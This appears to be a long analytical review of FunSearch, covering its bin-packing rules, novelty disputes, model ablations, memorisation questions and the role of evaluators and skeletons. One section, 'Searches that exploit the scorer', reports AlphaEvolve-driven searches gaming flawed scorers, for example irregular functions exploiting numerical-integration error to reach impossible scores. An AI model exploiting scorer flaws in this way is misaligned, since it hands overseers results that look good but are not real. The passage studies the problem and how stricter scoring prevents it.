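Its second place in the benchmark is less impressive than it sounds. In nine of the 12 data sets, the bins hold at least 1,000 units, so the cutoffs at 7 and 21 are tiny by comparison. The rule then behaves almost like first fit, a sound general rule, and its result says little about the value of the cutoffs. The OR rule from the main text won outright only on a set with bins of 100 to 150 units and 500 items per list, conditions close to those of the OR data. (One passage of the study ranks this rule eighth overall, and another gives that place to EoH.)

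Sim and colleagues confirmed the original results on data like those used in training. FunSearch's Weibull rule had an excess of 0.69% on lists of 5,000 items and 0.37% on lists of 10,000, compared with 4.14% and 4.00% for best fit. On lists of 1,000 items, its advantage over best fit was smaller (3.66% against 4.63%), and EoH did better than both, with 2.18%.

The team also used an evolutionary search to construct new lists. For each rule, it looked for 100 lists, with item sizes between 20 and 100, that the rule packed in fewer bins than any other. It succeeded for every rule except next fit. The researchers then ran each of the remaining nine rules on the 800 lists built for its rivals. The main text's OR rule came within 1% of the winner on 28% of them, the best OR rule on 20%, and best fit on 12%. FunSearch's Weibull rule almost never did. These lists have the same range of item sizes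 as the OR data. The OR rules' advantage over best fit therefore holds for new arrangements of familiar item sizes, but it doesn't carry over to most other distributions.

Sim and colleagues also adjusted the numerical constants in the evolved rules with a standard tuning program. This made little difference to the Weibull rule on data like its training data, but it made the best OR rule much worse. On OR4, that rule's excess rose from 2.47% to 5.16%, which is higher than best fit's 4.94%. The tuning program had used only five lists, so it may well have overfitted the constants to them.

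The researchers suggest that the rules are so specialized that tuning can't fix their poor results on other data. Their experiment can't show this, because all the lists used for tuning came from the original training distributions. Testing this would require tuning each rule on the new kind of data. Herrmann and Pallez did so with their own rule, choosing new cutoffs for several other uniform and Weibull distributions. The best of their variants beat the standard rules and the published evolved rules on each distribution. The comparison favors their rule because FunSearch's rules were not retuned, but it shows that the principle behind the OR rule also works well on data unlike the OR data.

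### Specialization as a purpose

A rule evolved for known data can be useful even if it fails on other data. In *CHAMP*, Asta, Özcan and Parkes (2016) evolved packing rules for ten known distributions, with specialization as an explicit aim. They argue that a user's items are likely to have particular characteristics, and that exploiting these automatically, without hiring an expert, is useful. If the characteristics change, the system can easily produce a new rule.

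Romera-Paredes and colleagues had the same use in mind, and the generalization they claim for the OR rule is to longer lists. The benchmark therefore doesn't refute their results, only the broader reading that FunSearch found a replacement for best fit.

Theory also gives reason to expect specialized rules to fail on other distributions. In *Online Bin Packing with Predictions*, Angelopoulos, Kamali and Shadkami (2021) studied an algorithm that receives a forecast of how often each item size will occur. It computes the best packing for a representative batch of items, then reserves places in bins to match. On long lists, the algorithm comes as close to the optimum as desired if the forecast is correct, but its guarantee worsens in proportion to any error. They prove that any algorithm that is near-optimal when its forecast is right must suffer a loss of this kind when it is wrong. FunSearch's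 rules receive no forecast, but their constants fit one distribution and so play a similar role.

Even within the Weibull family, the best method depends on the shape of the distribution. *Pattern based learning and optimisation through pricing for bin packing problem* (2024) reports tests on lists of 100,000 items. For a shape parameter of 5, where the sizes cluster around a typical value, best fit averaged 2,151 bins above the lower bound, and the best method that exploits the distribution averaged 384 above it. For a shape parameter of 0.5, which produces many small items, best fit averaged only 0.2 bins above the bound, while the same distribution-based method averaged 476 above it. Small items fill the gaps that best fit leaves, so another method could save almost no bins.

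The risk of adopting a tailored rule also depends on how much worse it could perform when conditions change. A rule that then uses 25% more bins than necessary is less risky than one that uses five times as many as necessary. Angelopoulos and colleagues limit this risk by combining their specialized algorithm with a robust general one, though the combination performs somewhat worse than the specialized algorithm alone when the forecast is right. Neither of FunSearch's published rules has such a safeguard.

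### The dispute over novelty

If the purpose is specialization, first fit and best fit are weak baselines, because neither uses any knowledge of the item sizes. This is Herrmann and Pallez's main criticism. They say they know of no earlier research on this version of the problem with Weibull item sizes, or with uniform item sizes whose minimum is above zero. They think the most likely explanation is that nobody considered these cases important. If so, beating general rules on them would be a low bar for a discovery.

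However, earlier research had covered these cases. Asta and colleagues tested their method on item sizes from 20 to 100 and bins of capacity 150, which is the OR distribution. Their work followed a smaller study by Özcan and Parkes (2011), in *Policy Matrix Evolution for Generation of Heuristics*. Angelopoulos and colleagues included Weibull data in their tests. Romera-Paredes and colleagues were therefore closer to the truth when they called the distributions "well-studied".

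But this correction doesn't help FunSearch's claim to novelty. Asta and colleagues used an ordinary genetic algorithm, without a language model, to evolve a table of scores, one for each combination of item size and free space. The search kept 75 tables at a time and ran for 200 iterations, so it tried at most about 15,000 tables. On lists of 100,000 items, the best table filled the bins to 97.88% on average, compared with 95.82% for best fit. The capacity of the bins used therefore exceeded the total size of the items by 2.2%, compared with 4.4% for best fit.

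The table removed about half of best fit's excess, as FunSearch's rule did on OR4. The comparison is rough, because the OR4 lists have 1,000 items and FunSearch's rule was still improving as the lists got longer. But it shows that large gains over best fit on this distribution had been published seven years before FunSearch.

Part of the strategy was also already known. For bins of capacity 20 and items of size 5 to 10, Asta and colleagues noticed that their evolved table mostly ruled out gaps of 1 to 4 units, which no later item can fill. It allowed a few, and performance became much worse when the researchers prohibited them all. They also found that the best rule depends on whether the list is short or long. In another of their tests, best fit and first fit beat the evolved rules on lists of 50 items.

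FunSearch did add a short program. A table for the OR distribution has 5,832 scores by the counting method in *CHAMP*. These tables looked irregular and performed worse when smoothed, so Asta and colleagues thought a neat formula was unlikely to represent them, though they didn't rule out simpler rules that also performed well. FunSearch's OR rule needs only two cutoffs, which makes it much easier to read than a table of thousands of scores. This supports the claim of Romera-Paredes and colleagues in the sense they intended.

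Herrmann and Pallez say that, besides performing well, a scientifically interesting idea should explain why a method works, make sense without the code, and help people design methods for other data. They reserve "mathematical discovery" for results that are also new and significant. They found 744 papers citing FunSearch by October 2025, 91 of which mentioned bin packing, but found none that built on the evolved rules.

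Herrmann and Pallez's own replacement is arguably a counterexample to part of this criticism. Its two cutoffs generalize the OR rule, make sense without the code, and work for other distributions. Herrmann and Pallez concede that their study seems to support the process FunSearch's creators envisioned, in which people examine a program and develop what they find, but object that the important patterns came from their experiments and weren't explicit in the programs. That is true of the Weibull rule, but the OR rule's cutoffs are written in its code.

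The case for calling the bin-packing result a "mathematical discovery" is much weaker, though Romera-Paredes and colleagues don't quite claim that it is one. Their abstract connects discoveries on "established open problems" to cap sets and presents bin packing as a demonstration that the method is general. In the bin-packing section, they claim to have found better rules than first fit and best fit "on simulated data", and both later studies confirm this for the distributions in question. But the paper's title refers to mathematical discoveries without distinguishing between the two problems, and Herrmann and Pallez are right that readers could take it to cover both.

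They say a convincing case would need an established problem and an improvement on the best results in the literature. A later use of FunSearch in bin packing comes closer. *The Art of Being Difficult* (2026) considers how badly best fit can perform when an adversary chooses the item sizes but the items arrive in random order. The best previous example, from 2021, made best fit use at least 1.3 times the optimal number of bins on average. With FunSearch's help, the researchers raised this figure to 1.5. This is a lower bound on best fit's worst case, so unlike the results for the evolved packing rules, it doesn't depend on a choice of test data.

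## What the language model contributed

Seven years before FunSearch, an ordinary genetic algorithm removed about half of best fit's excess on the OR distribution, so large gains in bin packing don't require a language model. The cap set results have no such precedent, and the most direct evidence of the language model's contribution to them comes from an experiment in which Romera-Paredes and colleagues replaced Codey with other sources of new programs and kept the rest of FunSearch.

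### Replacing Codey

The task was to find a full symmetric I(15,10), an admissible set of 3,003 vectors. The researchers made five runs with each of three sources: Codey, the open model StarCoder (15 billion parameters), and a procedure that edits programs at random.

| Source of new programs | Runs that found the full set | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Codey | 2 of 5 | every run beat the old lower bound on *C* |
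| StarCoder | 0 of 5 | found sets that beat the old bound |
| Random edits | 0 of 5 | at least 240 vectors short after more than 50 million programs |

The plotted comparison covers about 2.5 million programs per run, so the random edits eventually had about 20 times that many attempts. Romera-Paredes and colleagues conclude that using a language model is "clearly critical", but that FunSearch is robust to the choice of model as long as it writes code well enough.

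Two successes against none is weak evidence that Codey is better than StarCoder. If the models were equally good and two of the ten runs happened to succeed, both successes would fall to the same model 44% of the time (the two-sided *p*-value of Fisher's exact test). Codey would have needed four successes to StarCoder's none to bring this figure below 5%. Five runs per model can't show that the models are equally good either. If StarCoder's true success rate were 20%, half of what Codey achieved here, all five of its runs would still fail about a third of the time.

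Counted this way, random edits did no worse than StarCoder. Their sets fell 240 vectors short of the full set, or 8%, but a small number of separate mistakes could explain this. A symmetric I(15,10) consists of 101 groups of vectors, and the skeleton adds each group as a whole. By a hand count, one group has 243 vectors, twenty have 81 each, and the rest have 27 or fewer, so a single missing group could leave a gap of about this size. The stronger evidence against random edits is that tens of millions of further attempts didn't close the gap.

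By the size formula for partial sets, a set in this experiment needed only about 2,230 of the 3,003 vectors to beat the old bound on *C*. A set missing 240 vectors gives a bound of 2.2190, higher than the 2.2184 that FunSearch got from its I(12,7). If the best random run came close to the level that the supplement mentions, random edits also beat the old record, and StarCoder's success in doing so is weak evidence of what StarCoder contributed.

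The task was easy because the skeleton already contained the symmetry that people had found in one of Codey's programs. The experiment therefore measures what a language model adds after the main insight. The supplement reports no test of whether random edits could have found the I(12,7) that led to that insight, and it does not repeat the comparison on the eight-dimensional cap set or on bin packing.

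### How the random edits worked

The editing procedure works on one program at a time. It inserts a new variable at a random place and assigns it the result of a randomly chosen operation. Six of the possible operations, such as addition and taking a remainder, combine two values. The others, such as looking up an entry, squaring and finding the maximum, act on a single value or array. The inputs are existing variables or random constants.

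The procedure also alters existing operations, deleting each with probability 0.1. For each operation on two values, it has a 0.2 chance of substituting a different operation and a 0.2 chance of changing one of the inputs. Edits are therefore more likely to damage longer programs. A program with ten operations loses at least one in about 65% of edits.

Building up a useful formula this way is slow. A new variable cannot affect the score until the function's return value depends on it, so before then selection cannot favor a useful first step over useless code. A language model can write a complete formula and the line that uses it in one sample.

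Romera-Paredes and colleagues tuned the procedure by hand so that it could, in principle, reproduce some of FunSearch's best programs. Even with those programs to work from, they kept finding missing operations that they had to add. They take this as a sign of how much problem-specific work a language model saves, which seems fair, since nobody had to tell Codey which operations an admissible set might need.

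The tuning drew on known solutions, which gave random edits an advantage that nobody would have on an unsolved problem. But the procedure's published list of operations contains no comparisons, if-statements or loops, and the programs behind the 512-point cap set and the I(12,7) admissible set consist largely of these. Unlike Codey, it also can't combine two programs. The experiment shows that Codey beat this particular procedure, but a specialist in genetic programming might have built a stronger one.

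The random edits still did better than the researchers expected. They credit the skeleton and the evolutionary search for that.

### Genetic programming with and without a language model

Bin packing has a longer record of such specialist work. In a series of papers from 2006 to 2010, Edmund Burke and co-authors used genetic programming to evolve packing rules. The people who chose the building blocks for these rules supplied part of the knowledge of what a packing rule should look like.

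The idea of using a language model to make the changes also predates FunSearch. In *Evolution through large models*, Lehman, Gordon and colleagues (2022) argued that a model trained on code, which includes many successive versions of programs, can imitate the changes a person would be likely to make. Their system produced hundreds of thousands of working Python programs that design walking robots, a task absent from the model's training data. On this view, the model's main contribution is that more of the changes produce programs that run, and more of them do something sensible.

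A later comparison shows that this advantage depends on the problem. *Data-Driven Discovery of Interpretable Kalman Filter Variants* (Saketos, Kaltenbach and colleagues, 2025) compared a search modeled on FunSearch with conventional genetic programming. The target was the Kalman filter, a standard algorithm that estimates, for example, an object's position and speed from noisy measurements. The filter predicts the next state, then corrects the prediction with the new measurement. Under the test conditions, no other method has a lower average squared error than the filter's, which was 0.9951.

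Both searches nearly matched the filter on the prediction step alone. On the full algorithm, genetic programming reached an error of 0.9952 and a baseline that assembled programs at random reached 1.209, but the language-model search got no lower than 1.968. The study reports the same error for the raw measurements in two of its other tests, so the search may have produced a program that returns each measurement unchanged.

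The setup helped genetic programming considerably. The building blocks for its programs included matrix multiplication and inversion, which a Kalman filter needs, and the researchers capped program size at two operations more than the target. Genetic programming was also run 15 times, compared with twice for the language-model search, though on ordinary processors. When the researchers changed the conditions so that the Kalman filter was no longer optimal, the language-model search did better on two of three tests and genetic programming did better on the third. Well-chosen random changes can therefore outperform a language model if people know roughly which parts a solution needs, but people did not have that knowledge for FunSearch's open problems.

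### How much the model used the problem

Romera-Paredes and colleagues believe that Codey makes little use of context. They write that its suggestions are only marginally better than the programs already in the database. The discoveries come from accumulating many of these small improvements.

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, describes FunSearch in *Using a large language model to generate program mutations* (2024) as a genetic programming algorithm that calls a language model as a subroutine, millions of times, to vary one function. Compared with other uses of language models in mathematics, he finds this one "remarkable for the shallowness of the mathematical understanding that it seems to exhibit".

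One of Davis's premises, that the model is told neither what problem it is working on nor what the whole program is, is too strong. The model isn't told what the whole program is, but the cap set prompt does name the problem. How much Codey used this clue is an open question.

*Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* raises a related doubt about whether the model "understood" anything about the problem, pointing out that good priority functions appeared only after a long series of suggestions, with the genetic algorithm selecting among them. This is a good reason not to credit Codey with solving the cap set problem in any ordinary sense. It is weaker evidence about what Codey could have understood, since the system only prompted it to write the next version of a short function, never to reason about cap sets. Even a model with a deep knowledge of the subject would have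 had little chance to show it.

A footnote in *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery* (Ellenberg, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the model's background knowledge can matter a great deal even when the prompt doesn't name the problem. The paper presents a new version of FunSearch that mathematicians can run without special hardware; Jordan Ellenberg also worked on the original. In a simple example, the new version looks for a function that recognizes prime numbers. The prompt asks only for a function that decides whether an integer belongs to a set, without mentioning primes, yet the correct program often appeared in the first generation.

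They then changed the target to numbers that are five less than a prime. This is formally no harder, because a program only has to add 5 and run the same test, but the search had much more trouble with it. Prime tests are far more common in published code than tests for "five less than a prime". The footnote gives no success rates, but the result is consistent with a model that starts from familiar programs and reaches unfamiliar ones only with the help of the search.

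### Were the results already in the model?

Pushmeet Kohli, a co-author of the FunSearch paper and vice president of research at Google DeepMind, rejected the idea that the cap set result came from the model's training data. The Decoder, in *Google Deepmind's FunSearch cracks mathematical puzzles with a LLM*, quotes him as saying, "It's not in the training data—it wasn't even known." Romera-Paredes and colleagues also argue in their paper that beating the best known result is a clear sign that a discovery is new and that the model didn't retrieve it.

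Codey almost certainly couldn't have copied the 512-point cap set, or a program that generates it, from its training data, because the largest published set for that dimension had 496 points. The same applies to the admissible sets behind the new bounds on *C*.

But the argument covers only the finished result. Codey may have memorized useful pieces of it, such as the Hill cap, from which the 512-point set can be derived. The program itself shows little sign of this, since it contains none of the lists of positions that mathematicians use to describe the Hill cap. Only the earlier programs from the same run could show whether the idea of comparing mirrored entries appeared all at once or developed gradually.

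The argument doesn't apply where FunSearch only equaled a known result, as it did for cap sets in dimensions 3 to 7. It doesn't apply to bin packing either, because rules that beat best fit on the OR distribution, and the idea of avoiding small gaps, had already been published. The idea could have been in Codey's training data. The search would still have had to find cutoffs that suited its own training lists, but beating best fit isn't evidence that the strategy was missing from Codey's training data.

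A more direct way to test for recall is to hide what the problem is and see whether the search still succeeds. Saketos and colleagues did this with the Kalman filter. They assumed that their model had seen the algorithm in training, so they left out any description of the task and gave the inputs and outputs generic names. The search failed to find the full filter. In the later tests, where the prompt described the problem, the model could write out the Kalman filter correctly from the prompt alone.

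The two conditions also differed in other ways, so this isn't a clean experiment. Still, the model could recite an algorithm that its search failed to discover when the prompt gave no clue to it. A similar test for FunSearch would be to rename everything in the cap set prompt and repeat the runs with Codey. An unchanged success rate would support the claim that the model uses little context.

Ellenberg and colleagues warn that any model trained after FunSearch appeared may have the record-breaking program in its training data. A newer model that produces a 512-point cap set could therefore be repeating the published answer, which makes it harder to determine what the language model contributed.

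### Other models on the same problems

The models that Ellenberg and colleagues tested showed no sign of this. They ran seven commercial and open models on the eight-dimensional cap set, with eight runs each:

| Model | Average of the eight runs | Best run | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codestral Mamba | 390 | 448 | $0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 388 | 397 | $20 |
| Mistral Tiny | 387 | 448 | $0.80 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 382 | 396 | $8 |
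| Llama 3.3 70B | 375 | 392 | $0.88 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 368 | 394 | $3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 348 | 379 | $0.50 |

None of the 56 runs reached the old record of 496, let alone 512. If the published program was in any of these models' training data, the search didn't reproduce it.

Each run had a small budget of two million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), adjusted for price. At a few hundred tokens per program, this is enough for fewer than 10,000 programs, compared with about a million in an original run. Even the original system reached 512 in only 4 of 140 runs, so the failures don't show that these models are worse than Codey.

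Ellenberg and colleagues found little connection between a model's price and its results. GPT-4o cost 40 times as much per run as Codestral Mamba and did no better on average. The choice of model still mattered. On one task, Gemini's best run was worse than the average run with four of the other models. The ranking changed with the task. GPT-4o had the best average on a task about grid points with no isosceles triangles and one of the lowest on a task about sequences of integers, where Gemini had both the lowest average and the best single run. Ellenberg and colleagues advise trying several models.

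These results are consistent with the original claim that the exact choice of model isn't critical, at least early in a search. They don't show which models would get from 448 to 512, the part of the search that produced the discovery.

Saketos and colleagues repeated the bin-packing experiment on the OR data to check their own version of the system. Their model was a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which they ran for six days on four graphics processors. The excess figures for the best rule were:

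| Test lists | Best fit | FunSearch with Codey | Repetition with DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR1 (120 items) | 5.81% | 5.30% | 5.30% |
| OR2 (250 items) | 6.06% | 4.19% | 4.92% |
| OR3 (500 items) | 5.37% | 3.11% | 4.20% |
| OR4 (1,000 items) | 4.94% | 2.47% | 3.92% |

The repetition confirms that another model can find a rule that beats best fit and also works on longer lists, but the new rule's advantage was smaller. On OR2, OR3 and OR4 it removes about a fifth of best fit's excess, while FunSearch's rule removes between 31% and 50%. The model may not have caused any of this difference, because the search settings and probably the number of samples also differed, and each column shows only one selected rule.

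Saketos and colleagues also tried other DeepSeek models. Those with fewer than 14 billion parameters tended to write repetitive, poor programs, and larger ones were too slow and expensive. Models below some minimum quality seem to be of little use in this kind of search, but that minimum probably depends on the model family and the prompt.

### Training the model during the search

Much smaller models than these have made progress on bin packing. Surina, Mansouri and colleagues (2025) used three models with 1 to 3.8 billion parameters in *Algorithm Discovery With LLMs*. They mainly studied whether a model improves if it learns from the search, which Codey could not do in FunSearch because its weights were fixed.

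EvoTune alternates between searching and training. Its search works much like FunSearch, but the prompts also include the scores of the two earlier programs and instructions to reason about what makes the better one better. At intervals, EvoTune pairs programs generated from the same prompt, matching a higher-scoring program with a lower-scoring one, or a working program with one that failed. It then trains the model with direct preference optimization, which adjusts the weights so that the model is more likely to write the better program in each pair.

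Too much training of this kind would make the model write the same few programs over and over, and an evolutionary search fails without variety. EvoTune therefore penalizes the model for moving far from its original behavior, using a form of the penalty that discourages it from dropping any kind of output altogether. On bin packing, this form led to better programs and a greater number of distinct scores than the usual form.

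The researchers ran each system ten times and measured how far the 50 best programs of each run were, on average, from the optimum. These are the results for bin packing on new test lists (lower is better):

| Model | 9,600 programs, no training | 22,400 programs, no training | 22,400 programs, with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion) | 4.52 | 3.77 | 3.21 |
| Phi 3.5 Mini (3.8 billion) | 3.99 | 3.19 | 2.80 |
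| Granite 3.1 (2 billion) | 3.20 | 2.97 | 2.82 |

All three models did better with training. The gain is clear for Llama and Phi, but for Granite it is small enough to be chance, given the reported standard errors of 0.07 and 0.08. The comparison gives both systems the same number of programs but doesn't count the extra computing time that training takes. Surina and colleagues also report that training almost always raised the programs' average score, but that improving the best programs required more careful tuning.

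The columns without training are just as informative about the original dispute, because only the model varies in them. Granite with 9,600 programs did about as well as Phi with 22,400 and better than Llama with 22,400, so at this scale a better model made up for having less than half as many samples. But the gap between the best and worst model shrank from 1.32 to 0.80 as the search went on. If it kept shrinking, the choice of model would matter much less after a million samples, which is roughly what Romera-Paredes and colleagues say they observed. This is an extrapolation, because no search in this study ran that long.

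A much stronger model might also need far fewer samples. FunSearch's successor, AlphaEvolve, needs thousands of samples where FunSearch needed millions, which Davis (2025) calls "remarkable and unexpected" in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*. However, the two systems differ in much more than the model.

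## What the evaluator and the hand-written skeleton contributed

In the test on I(15,10), random edits produced large admissible sets without any language model, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues partly credited the skeleton. People wrote both the skeleton and the evaluator before the search began.

### Rejecting and ranking

The evaluator rejects programs that fail or give invalid output and scores the rest. The database uses those scores to select programs for the model's next prompt. Romera-Paredes and colleagues emphasize the rejection step when they introduce the evaluator, writing that it "guards against confabulations and incorrect ideas".

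The cap set skeleton excludes every vector that would complete a line, so the finished set is always a cap set. The specification in the main text checks this anyway, but the full code in the supplement omits the check, and `evaluate` simply counts the vectors. The evaluator still rejects programs that crash or exceed their limits. Similarly, the bin-packing skeleton passes the evolved function only those bins that have room for the item, so no bin can overflow, and the final check is a precaution.

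Codey's programs only had to set the order in which vectors were tried, not establish that the resulting set was a cap set. In these problems, the skeleton provides most of the protection against wrong answers, and the evaluator matters mainly because it ranks the programs.

### Why the score has to be graded

The evaluator scores each program by the size of the cap set it produces. In dimension 8, the starting function gives 256 vectors. A program that reaches 288 displaces it from the prompts, and later samples build on the better program. If the evaluator had reported only whether a set beat the old record of 496, the starting function would have received the same score as a program that reached 400 or 496. The database would have put all these programs in one cluster, where it only prefers shorter programs, and the search would have drifted among short programs until one happened to beat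 the record.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues say that FunSearch works best when a problem has a fast evaluator, a "rich" score that measures improvement, and a skeleton with one isolated part to evolve. In 2023 they considered theorem proving outside its scope because it was unclear how to score an unfinished proof. A proof checker accepts a complete proof and rejects everything else, so an attempt missing one step scores the same as nonsense. Counting valid steps would give a graded score, but an attempt with many valid steps may be no closer to a proof.

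The FunSearch paper contrasts theorem proving with MAX-SAT, where partial success can be scored. An ordinary SAT problem requires every condition to hold, while the goal in MAX-SAT is to satisfy as many as possible. An attempt that satisfies 95 of 100 conditions fails the SAT problem but scores 95 on MAX-SAT, and a search can try to improve on that score.

Other systems can supply the proofs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's successor, on 67 mathematical problems. One was to find small Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction. AlphaEvolve found a general construction, Google's Deep Think system proved that it works, and AlphaProof translated the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The evolutionary search only had to find the construction, which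 received a graded score based on its size.

Even a graded score can be too coarse. For a problem about cylinders that all touch one another, Georgiev and colleagues used a score based on distances rather than a count of touching cylinders, and the search was faster and more successful. For the kissing problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one, they fixed the number of spheres and added up the overlaps between them, so an almost valid arrangement scored better than one far from valid. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve raised the best known number from 592 to 593. FunSearch did not need this kind of partial credit because its skeletons never produce an almost valid set.

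However, a finer score doesn't guarantee success. In the Erdős discrepancy problem, the aim is to find a long sequence of +1s and −1s in which the running sum of every *d*th term stays between −2 and 2, for any *d*. Georgiev and colleagues scored each sequence by its length plus a fraction that depended on how many of these sums would go out of range at the next term. AlphaEvolve reached a length of 200 without guidance and 380 with a hint, far below the known maximum of 1,160.

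### What the greedy skeleton guarantees

In dimension 8, even the worst possible ordering of the vectors leads to a cap set of at least 115 points. The skeleton goes through every vector, so each one it leaves out must complete a line with two vectors in the set. Each pair in the set excludes exactly one other vector. A set of *k* vectors therefore excludes at most *k*(*k* − 1)/2, and together with its own members it has to account for the whole grid:

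$$k + \frac{k(k-1)}{2} \ge 6{,}561.$$

The smallest *k* that satisfies this is 115. (In the supplement's version of the skeleton, a function can also remove a vector by giving it a priority of minus infinity. The set could then be smaller than 115, but it would still be a cap set.)

A bad priority function can therefore make the set smaller but never invalid, which makes the search much more tolerant of mistakes. If a program had to list all 512 vectors and got one wrong, the evaluator would reject the whole list. With the skeleton, a badly ranked vector may block some better ones, but the program still gets a score. The function that produced the 512-point set relies on the skeleton's line check to keep the set valid.

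Romera-Paredes and colleagues applied the same greedy design to other problems by changing the rule for which candidates to exclude. In one, symbols are arranged in a ring, and a noisy channel can confuse each symbol with its two neighbors. The task is to find as many code words of a given length as possible that the channel cannot confuse with one another. For 11 symbols and words of length four, FunSearch found 754 words, compared with a previous best of 748. Another problem is to find large sets that contain no "corner", which is three points in the shape of an L. FunSearch raised the lower bound on the growth rate of such sets from 3.391 to 3.421 in one version of the problem and from 7 to 7.280 in another. A person still had to write the exclusion rule for each problem. For corners, the rule required a separate program that solves a system of linear inequalities.

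A fixed skeleton can also rule out good solutions. In principle, the cap set skeleton doesn't, since it can build any complete cap set, though a short function may not be able to produce the necessary order. The bin-packing skeleton restricts the search because it keeps no record of earlier items, so FunSearch could not have found a rule that learns the distribution of items as it goes.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues accept this drawback. They found that a skeleton improved results overall, and they explain that it lets the model concentrate on the critical part. Without one, the model also has to rewrite familiar code, which gives it more chances to make a mistake that ruins the whole program.

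### The version without a skeleton

They tested this claim on the search for a full symmetric I(15,10). In the version "without skeleton", the model had to write code that output the whole ordered list of candidate vectors, which meant generating the candidates correctly as well as putting them in a good order. A hand count gives 2,432 candidates if vectors that differ only by the permitted rotations count as one.

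None of this version's five runs found the full set, while two of the complete system's five did. Those counts alone are weak evidence, but Romera-Paredes and colleagues also compared the average size of the largest set found so far. They call the skeleton and the repeated evolution of prompts "particularly critical" on that measure, which puts this version among the worst tested.

The name "without skeleton" is misleading, because this version still had a greedy procedure that went through the model's list in order and skipped any vector that broke the rules, so the result was always valid. This version also still searched for a symmetric set. The experiment therefore measures how much it helps to ask for a score for one vector instead of for a complete ordered list.

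This large difference is surprising because either kind of program can express any order. A likely reason is that code for a whole list can go wrong in more ways. For example, if it leaves out some candidates, the greedy procedure can't add them back.

In a stricter test, the model would write a program that outputs the finished admissible set, with no greedy procedure to repair it, and the evaluator would have to reject invalid sets. The supplement reports no such test, so the value of the validity guarantee itself is unmeasured. It could well be larger than the effect found in the experiment.

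The need for a skeleton probably also depends on the language model. According to a comparison that Georgiev and colleagues reproduce from the first AlphaEvolve paper, FunSearch evolves a single function of up to 10 to 20 lines, whereas AlphaEvolve evolves a whole file of up to hundreds of lines and benefits from stronger models. In most of their searches for constructions, AlphaEvolve wrote the search procedure itself. Each procedure had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to find the best object it could, and was scored on that object's quality. These procedures replaced much of what FunSearch's skeleton did, but people still had to supply the evaluator.

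### Exact scores and sampled scores

A cap set's score is exact, and it remains valid no matter how many programs the search tried first. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), a benchmark paper, relies on the same property. Its problems are hard to solve, but a deterministic program can check the answers.

The number of bins that a rule uses on a given list is just as exact. But a packing rule also has to work on other lists, and the score is only a biased estimate of how well it will do there. A search that tries a million rules on the same 20 lists will favor some that happen to suit those lists, so the best training score tends to be too good. The separate validation and test lists correct for this bias, but they can't show how a rule handles different kinds of items, on which the Weibull rule later failed badly.

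Mathematical problems can have the same weakness when the question is about a trend. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for sets of *N* numbers, modulo a prime, that have few distinct sums and few distinct products. In the best general constructions, the larger of these two counts is about $N^{3/2}$. For primes around a billion, AlphaEvolve found sets where it was slightly smaller, which looked like a better growth rate. The researchers concluded that the advantage came from the small size of the sets and would become negligible as the sets grew. The counts were correct but gave little evidence about larger primes.

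FunSearch's bounds on *C* also concern growth, but they don't require extrapolating from a few cases, because a proof turns a single finite admissible set into a valid lower bound.

Human proofs also made these sets easier to check. The set behind the 2.2202 bound has 237,984 vectors, so testing every triple directly would take about 2.2 quadrillion tests. Romera-Paredes and colleagues proved that for symmetric sets, checking one representative of each group of rotated vectors is enough. By a hand count, there are fewer than 2,472 representatives and so at most 2.5 billion triples, almost a million times fewer. The skeleton includes a table of the 35 combinations of patterns that this check has to look for. The problem was therefore easy to evaluate partly because of the researchers' work.

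### Searches that exploit the scorer

A search keeps whatever scores highest, even if the high score comes from a mistake in the scorer. Georgiev and colleagues observed this repeatedly with AlphaEvolve and called it a "cheating phenomenon".

The clearest case was the first problem the researchers tried, which asks for a function that overlaps as much as possible with shifted copies of itself, relative to the square of its total area. The best possible ratio lies between 0.37 and 0.411. The researchers let AlphaEvolve propose any function and estimated the integrals numerically. Numerical integration samples a function at a finite number of points, so the estimate can be far off if the function changes sharply between them. AlphaEvolve always ended up with a highly irregular function that exploited this error and got an impossibly high score.

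With hindsight, the researchers using AlphaEvolve would have allowed only bounded step functions with steps of a fixed width. That setup worked on several related problems, where AlphaEvolve improved the known bounds. Like FunSearch's skeletons, it removes the opportunity to cheat by restricting what a program can submit.

Some of the other loopholes arose when a condition had to hold everywhere, such as a function never being negative, but the scorer tested it only at selected points. Others arose when scorers used cheap language models that gave unreliable answers. A stricter scorer would close many of these loopholes, but it is usually slower, and an evolutionary search needs many scores. For one problem, Georgiev and colleagues compared a fast scorer that used rounded decimals with a slower, more reliable one that used exact fractions. For another, they tested polynomials at relatively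 few points during the search and rechecked the results at more points afterward.

A program could exploit a flaw in the evaluator by accident, even though FunSearch leaves the evaluator's code out of the prompt. The database would then favor that program, and the model would produce variations on it.

The cap set scorer offers little to exploit. Its line check uses whole numbers, so there are no rounding errors. Anyone can also test the final set with separate code, as Holden did for the 512 points. In the bin-packing specification, the evolved function receives a copy of the list of free spaces, so it can't cheat by overwriting the numbers to make room in the real bins.

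The researchers could not tell from the training score whether a rule was tailored to the length of the Weibull training lists, so they had to exclude functions that explicitly used the number of bins.

### What people decided in advance

The specifications contain many human decisions, and some gave the search much more help than others:

| Decision | Cap sets | Symmetric admissible sets | Online bin packing |
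|---|---|---|---|
| What to look for | a large cap set | a way to combine known cap sets | a rule for placing items |
| Form of the solution | greedy, in an order fixed beforehand | greedy, adding whole groups of rotated vectors | highest-priority bin with room, no memory |
| Starting function | constant | constant | best fit |
| Score | number of vectors | number of vectors after rotation | minus the number of bins |
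| Test cases | chosen dimensions | chosen length and number of nonzero entries | lists from a chosen distribution |

The cap set specification contains the definition of a cap set and a standard greedy method, neither of which indicates which 512 vectors to choose. Someone who knew only the definition could have written it. Choosing this problem and expressing it in this form took judgment, but it seems an exaggeration to call the specification itself part of the discovery.

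The symmetry in the admissible-set specification is different because it guides the search. The researchers found it in a program that FunSearch generated, and it should count as part of the discovery.

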